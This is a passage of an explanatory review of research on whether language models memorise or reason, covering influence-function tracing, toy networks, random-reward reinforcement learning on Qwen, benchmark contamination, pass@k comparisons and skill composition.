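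Yet the same training made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of them, with answers but no reasoning, it solved 52% of new ones. A random guess would be right once in 256 tries. It also solved around 90% of puzzles with four or five people, although all its training puzzles had eight. There are about 10²⁴ eight-person puzzles, so it can't have memorized the answers to the new ones.

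As training went on, the memorisation score rose, but the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles when they were changed slightly. This is possible because the score also counts how many puzzles the model solves. If a model goes from solving 30% of puzzles and failing four fifths of those after a small change, to solving 90% and failing three fifths, its score rises from 0.24 to 0.54 even though its solutions have become more robust. Memorising and reasoning aren't alternatives for such a model, since it did both and got better at both together.

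One experiment is harder to interpret, because Llama improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one person. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the parts that were right. But if a five-person answer is equally likely to contain one, two, three, four or five errors, each person's label is wrong 60% of the time. Llama may have learned only to give a complete answer in the right form. GPT-4o-mini, which was initially stronger, did not improve when all its training answers were wrong.

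### Tracing answers to training documents

Fine-tuning experiments leave open where a large model's existing skills came from. To find out, researchers would ideally remove one document from the original training data, train the model again and see what changed, but that is far too expensive. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect instead:

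influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log probability of the model's answer, L is the model's error on document x, and H describes how sharply the total training error curves around θ. The term −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the parameters would shift if document x counted slightly more in training, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the answer's log probability. In a smaller check, the researchers removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

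The researchers applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to five million documents sampled from the models' training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
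| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Times the answer to a mathematical question appeared there | 2 | 0 |
| Slope questions with an explanation of the method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The influential documents differed from one factual question to the next. Mathematical questions of the same type tended to share influential documents even when the numbers differed, and many of those documents showed how to do the calculation. One was JavaScript code that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents, so similar wording alone doesn't explain the pattern. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them, instead of retrieving answers.

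Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because an answer can't be influential if it isn't in the sample. When the researchers searched part of the sample, they found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so these results were available but had little influence. They found only three intermediate results in total for the slope questions and the linear equations. The lack of influential answers is therefore evidence against retrieval mainly for the arithmetic questions, which only the smaller model received. For slopes, the argument has to rest on the influential explanations.

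The sample was also a small part of the training data. Ruis and colleagues concede that the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely for such simple sums. They don't deny that models sometimes retrieve answers to problems that appear often in training. Because Cohere's training data is private, outsiders can't repeat the study on the same documents.

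### Models with fully open training data

Outsiders can do this kind of work on models whose developers publish the training data along with the parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of such models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, including one that writes out its reasoning and comes close to the best open-weight models of its size. Anyone can trace that reasoning back to the training documents. The developers also released versions of the models from intermediate stages of training.

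*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) uses an earlier open model, OLMoE, to look for the delayed jump outside toy problems. A large model finishes memorising different texts at different times, unlike a network trained on a single table. The researchers therefore took ten versions from across its training and recorded when the error on each training text became low and stayed low. They compared this with when the model began to answer test questions correctly in mathematics, code and two other areas. With ten versions, they can date either event only to within about a tenth of the training. The design can still test whether a prediction from tiny networks holds for a real language model.

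### Recht's objection

Recht's example of an uninformative experiment is training a transformer from scratch on planetary orbits, without all the language on the internet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports such an experiment. Its transformer was trained on ten million sequences of planetary positions and predicted orbits very accurately. But when the researchers tested what it relied on to extrapolate, they found little sign that it used the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that matter in Newton's mechanics.

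Recht is right that the orbit model's failure is no evidence that language models lack Newtonian mechanics, since language models are trained on physics textbooks and the orbit model was not. The failure may not hold for other transformers trained on orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from the observation that the reason for it was unclear. The experiment does show that accurate predictions on new data don't prove that a model of any size has found the underlying law.

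Positive results from small models are stronger evidence than negative ones. Nanda and colleagues' network is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained to predict the next token can only store and recombine its examples. It proves that such training can produce a general procedure, but not that it did so in any particular language model. They trained the network on the same few thousand sums up to 40,000 times, which is very different from how developers train large models on web text.

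Supporters of small experiments can also argue that such experiments supply hypotheses to test on large models. The best example is the Clock algorithm, which researchers knew from small networks before they found signs of it in language models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a network that generates images.

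A mechanism found in one network may not carry over to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings was enough to make networks learn modular addition by a qualitatively different method. If two small networks can differ this much on the same task, researchers shouldn't infer a large model's method from a small one's without examining the large model. Ye and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4, though they noticed that GPT-4 made similar mistakes, such as calculating quantities it didn't need.

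Recht's "nothing" is therefore too strong, but his criticism does apply to anyone who draws conclusions about ChatGPT directly from a toy network. His other complaint, that researchers can learn little from even open-weight models because nobody knows what they were trained on, doesn't apply to a model like Olmo 3, whose training data is public. Researchers could remove from that data every document that explains how to calculate a slope, retrain the model, and test whether it could still calculate one. Doing this at 32 billion parameters would be very expensive for a single skill, but a smaller version would still be trained on much of what language models are usually trained on.

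## Reinforcement learning with random rewards: whether training teaches mathematics

Researchers can also keep the training problems the same and change what they reward. They have done this with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the training behind most reasoning models, to test whether it teaches a model mathematics or only helps it use abilities it already has.

### How the training works

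In each round, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, the method used in most of these experiments, then scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. This requires no worked solutions. If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

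Game-playing programs trained with reinforcement learning have discovered strategies nobody had shown them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread belief that language models also learn new ways of reasoning from this training. The main evidence was that scores rose, often by a lot, but scores can rise for at least three other reasons.

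| Why the score rose | If the rewards are random | If the untrained model gets a better prompt | On newly written problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training taught the model new mathematics | No gain | Little gain | The gain remains |
| Training brought out an ability the model already had | Possibly a gain | Possibly a gain | The gain remains |
| Training fixed the format of the answers | Possibly a gain | A similar gain | The gain remains |
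| Training helped the model recall test problems it had seen | Possibly a gain | Possibly a gain | The gain disappears |

### A placebo for training

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a model's improvement from reinforcement learning is due to the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, keeping the training problems and method the same and changing only the rule for giving rewards. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

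| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains something in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Only the random reward is unrelated to the quality of the model's work. A wrong answer that the model often gives may come from mostly sound working, so rewarding it can still reinforce some good steps. The model improved when the chance of a random reward was 50%, and also when it was 70%, 30% or 0.1%.

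Random and incorrect rewards did little for other models, Llama and OLMo, or made them worse, though correct rewards improved OLMo. This difference matters because many researchers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen. Two of those methods mostly failed when Shao and colleagues tried them on other model families.

The gains from random rewards also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards clearly did better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

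### What the random rewards brought out

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, but only about 28% of those without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35%, which does not fit the overall score.) After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 95% of its answers.

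If the two success rates had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. That estimate assumes that code would help equally on the problems where the model had not been using it. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of code directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did not normally write code for these problems, from 36.8% to 15.2%.

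Code use can't fully explain the gains. Giving the format reward only to answers without Python eliminated the gain, but applying the same restriction when rewarding incorrect answers left the gain on MATH-500 intact. When correct answers were rewarded, the model first wrote more code, then less as it got better at solving problems in words. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to have had an effect that random rewards did not.

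Random rewards can push a model in a particular direction even though good and bad answers are equally likely to earn them. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safety limit that stops an update from raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its earlier value. A token with a probability of 0.5 hits the limit at 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.85 would hit it at 1.02. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits the second token's rise. Random updates would then, on balance, favour whatever the model already tends to write.

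Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, Qwen often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculate that the clipped part of the training signal is at most about a seventeenth of the unclipped part. This calculation is less decisive than it looks, because the unclipped part points in random directions and tends to cancel out, while a small bias from clipping adds up over hundreds of steps. The runs are better evidence, but they conflict with those of Shao and colleagues, whose model didn't show the same steady improvement without clipping. Their unclipped runs could also rise or fall by chance, so a handful of them can't settle the matter.

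Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose that n of a group's G answers are right. Correct rewards would give those answers a total push of n(G − n)/G. The expected damage from random rewards is the same amount, so the remaining push is zero on average for both strong and weak models. The theory may explain why strong models have smoother training runs, but not why they improve.

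### The starting score

The gains look smaller if the untrained model's true score was above 49.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with official and standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. Chandak and colleagues suspect ordinary causes, such as prompts that did not suit the model, answers cut off too early and programs that failed to find the final answer.

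*Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's review of the paper, puts the better starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 at 64.3%. Measured from that score, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2, and the gain from format rewards disappears. The 70.8% reached with random rewards is about 2.2 standard errors above 64.3% if the two scores are treated as independent, so a small real effect is likely but not certain.

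Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not perfectly fair, because some of the better scores came from prompts with solved examples. But if a prompt can produce the same improvement, training could have produced it without teaching the model any mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group found that a prompt of irrelevant text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

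### Test problems in the training data

The results depend on the test's age, which suggests contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the opening words of test problems. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect n-th power?", exactly as in MATH-500, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

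The table shows what happened when the models received the first 60% of each problem.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the MATH-500 problem word for word | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| Gave the right answer to the incomplete MATH-500 problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Completed a problem from a newer test word for word | 0% | 0% |
| Gave the right answer to the incomplete newer problem | 2.0% | 1.0% |

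The newer test, a May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, is a good control because if Qwen were merely good at guessing how mathematical questions end, it should have completed some of its problems too. Qwen's training data almost certainly included many MATH-500 problems, probably with solutions.

Contamination alone can't explain why the score rose, because Qwen had already seen the problems before reinforcement learning. Something in the training must have made the stored answers easier to retrieve. Wu and colleagues suggest that the right answers already had high probabilities, and that the model only had to learn to present them in the expected format. They found that much of the apparent gain brought Qwen back to the level it had reached without the official chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies Qwen's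 layers and proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

However, recall of whole answers can't explain everything Qwen did. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped writing code when they retold the problems as different stories. Qwen seems to have memorised a type of solution more than a list of answers. A useful test would compare the gain from random rewards on the MATH-500 problems that Qwen can complete with the gain on those it can't.

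Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps that could not have been published before, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step ones. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, it was unstable and gained little or nothing, and its performance collapsed when only bad answers were rewarded. They conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500.

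This goes further than the experiment allows, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. They require long calculations with decimals but no choice of method, so a habit such as writing code may be less useful. The researchers also had to change the correct reward. The model almost never got every decimal right, so they gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

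where a is the model's answer and b is the right one. (The published formula adds a tiny number to |b| to avoid division by zero.) An answer of 100.2 instead of 100 earns 0.899. This reward carries much more information than a simple right or wrong, which may have widened the gap between correct and random rewards.

Chen and colleagues object that random rewards also helped models outside the Qwen-Math family. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the run collapsed. But they say that both DeepSeek-R1 and the model this version was built from show signs of contamination on the same test. The result shows that the effect is not peculiar to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination.

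### Random rewards on new problems

The best evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation comes from OLMo-2, a model with published training data and intermediate versions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to versions from different stages of training and tested them on newly generated school word problems.

| Version of OLMo-2 | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
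|---|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | Near zero | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| After 3,896 billion tokens of general text | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| After 5 billion more tokens, with more task-focused text | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 points |

The problems were new, so the last version can't have memorized their answers. It may still have been familiar with the type of problem, since the extra training text was chosen partly to prepare the model for such tasks.

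The effect was also erratic. Only four of the eight runs behind the average gain of 26.8 points reached high scores, between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. The averages are a fairer measure than the best of many runs, which Mao and colleagues often report, because picking the best run requires knowing the right answers.

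Two of their experiments show that the starting model matters. In one, they trained the last two versions in the table on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version wrote the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Chen's theory can't explain this difference, because both versions were trained on the same accidentally rewarded answers.

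In the other experiment, the researchers replaced each question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23%. Random tokens contain no mathematics to learn, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had.

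Mao and colleagues concede that the training may only have given the model a more reliable way to produce its answers. Other researchers doubt that the gains are real. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Oertell's group, who found that random rewards did not consistently help and attributed the reported gains to details of the training method and the evaluation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

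Random rewards are a useful control whatever explains their effect, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using them routinely. For Qwen on MATH-500, this control shows that even a gain of 20 points is poor evidence that training taught the model mathematics. For the middle version of OLMo-2, it suggests that training with correct rewards did teach the model, since those rewards added 79.5 points and random ones only 4.3.

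### Comparing models over many attempts

Even a gain that depends on correct rewards may come from an ability the model already had. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has some way of solving it, and training may only make that way more frequent. Yue and colleagues therefore gave trained and untrained models many attempts and compared them by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

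1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose that training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 50%.

| Success per attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, before training | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 50%, after training | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0%, for a model that cannot solve it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained model seems to have a new skill when it and the original model each get one attempt at a problem, but the difference disappears when each gets 100. A model with no way of solving the problem would still fail after 100 attempts.

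Yue and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the untrained ones overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one science and mathematics benchmark, an untrained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate training run, the success rate per attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

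An untrained model can overtake a trained one as the number of attempts grows if training concentrates the model's answers on fewer methods. Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set per attempt, and training raises this to 60% for four fifths of the problems but lowers it to zero for the rest. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 5% to 48%. If the model gets 100 attempts and needs only one to be correct, training lowers the score from 99.4% to 80%.

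The untrained models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes good answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. The untrained model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones, though they checked this on only two problems.

As a positive control, the study included a model that had learned from solutions written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. The distilled model beat its untrained version at every k, so pass@k can detect an expanded range of abilities when there is one.

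### Objections to pass@k

A model that gets many attempts may hit the right answer by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number up to 999, so random guessing would find it at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the untrained model had one for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. The AIME sample is tiny, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

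The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed, is harder to justify. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing random characters would eventually produce a proof, but they answer that their models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts. Still, no particular k separates having an ability from lacking it, and for a student who asks only once, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 50% is most of what matters.

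Training can also turn a small chance of success into a large one by making the model more reliable at steps it already knows. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time. It will complete the solution less than once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, it will succeed about 13% of the time. Its pass@256 on that problem rises from almost zero to almost 100%, although it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this relationship to argue that training on solvable problems can make previously unsolvable ones solvable. If that is right, training can sometimes "teach" a model to solve new problems by "bringing out" skills it already has.

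*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes a different objection. Too much training on problems that a model can already solve makes its answers more alike, which lowers pass@256 whether or not the model has also learned something new. A lower overall score can therefore hide gains on particular problems. Among the problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training, the researchers found that a fair number became solvable during training.

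This result needs a control, because some of those failures will have been bad luck. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts about 28% of the time, but it has a 72% chance of at least one success in another 256. Giving the untrained model another 256 attempts at the same problems would show how many it can solve without training. A second experiment avoids this issue. When the researchers trained the model only on problems where none of eight attempts had succeeded, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on both benchmarks.

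Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also found a rise when they tested a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on GSM8K at 13 stages of training. Its success on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the training only made existing abilities easier to use. The high initial pass@256 supports this conclusion for most problems, but the increase is what one would expect if training had taught the model something. They also trained classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal state, and the classifiers were no more accurate at later stages of the model's training. Since the model hardly improved, this is weak evidence about training that produces larger gains.

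### Combining known skills

Competition problems are a poor test of whether training creates a skill, because nobody can list the skills a model starts with. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, avoids this problem by using made-up functions on strings of letters. According to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses 24 of these functions, the model knows each function separately and is tested on whether it can apply one to the output of another. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, then g turns "cat" into "catt", and f(g("cat")) is "ttac".

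Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it already knows. The functions are artificial, so contamination is not a plausible explanation. People also build most new mathematical skills from old ones. For example, a pupil who can add and multiply still has to learn long multiplication. So the fact that the model already had all the parts doesn't show that it learned nothing new.

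Later studies disagree about what the training must include. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems. When the model had already trained on worked solutions with two parts, reinforcement learning greatly improved its results on problems with three to five parts. When it had seen only the separate parts, reinforcement learning didn't help. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan's result. Reinforcement learning may have failed because a model that never combines the parts correctly by chance earns no reward to learn from. The studies may differ mainly in how often their models succeeded at the start.

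The type of training problem matters too. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on separate operations with training on tasks that combine them, and concluded that the separate skills were not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved models on individual skills, but not on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

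Training on combined problems can carry over to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving one required the answer to the other, then tested them on chains of three. A four-billion-parameter model averaged a 69.4% success rate per attempt on these chains after training on pairs, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. The models could already solve many chains of three without training on pairs, so the gain may be greater reliability rather than a new ability.

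Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the form of the solutions as well as their number. In their task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, which may be balanced, as in (a + b) × (c + d), or nested, as in a + (b × (c + d)), which has to be worked out from the inside. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and use structures they had not seen in training. They learned the balanced structures before the deeply nested ones and remained unreliable on some of the deeply nested ones. If training had only made the model repeat its most successful training solutions, the model should have failed on the new structures.

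These results support the narrower claim that training can teach a model to combine skills it already has, at least when some of its early attempts succeed or it has seen simpler combinations. None of the results shows a model acquiring a basic skill from right-or-wrong rewards alone.

Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from modest amounts of training. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to training on the scale of open-source projects, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond what it could do before reinforcement learning. The companies with the largest training runs could answer this by taking the versions of their models from before reinforcement learning and giving them thousands of attempts at the problems the finished models solve. Outsiders can't run this test because the companies don't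 release those earlier versions.
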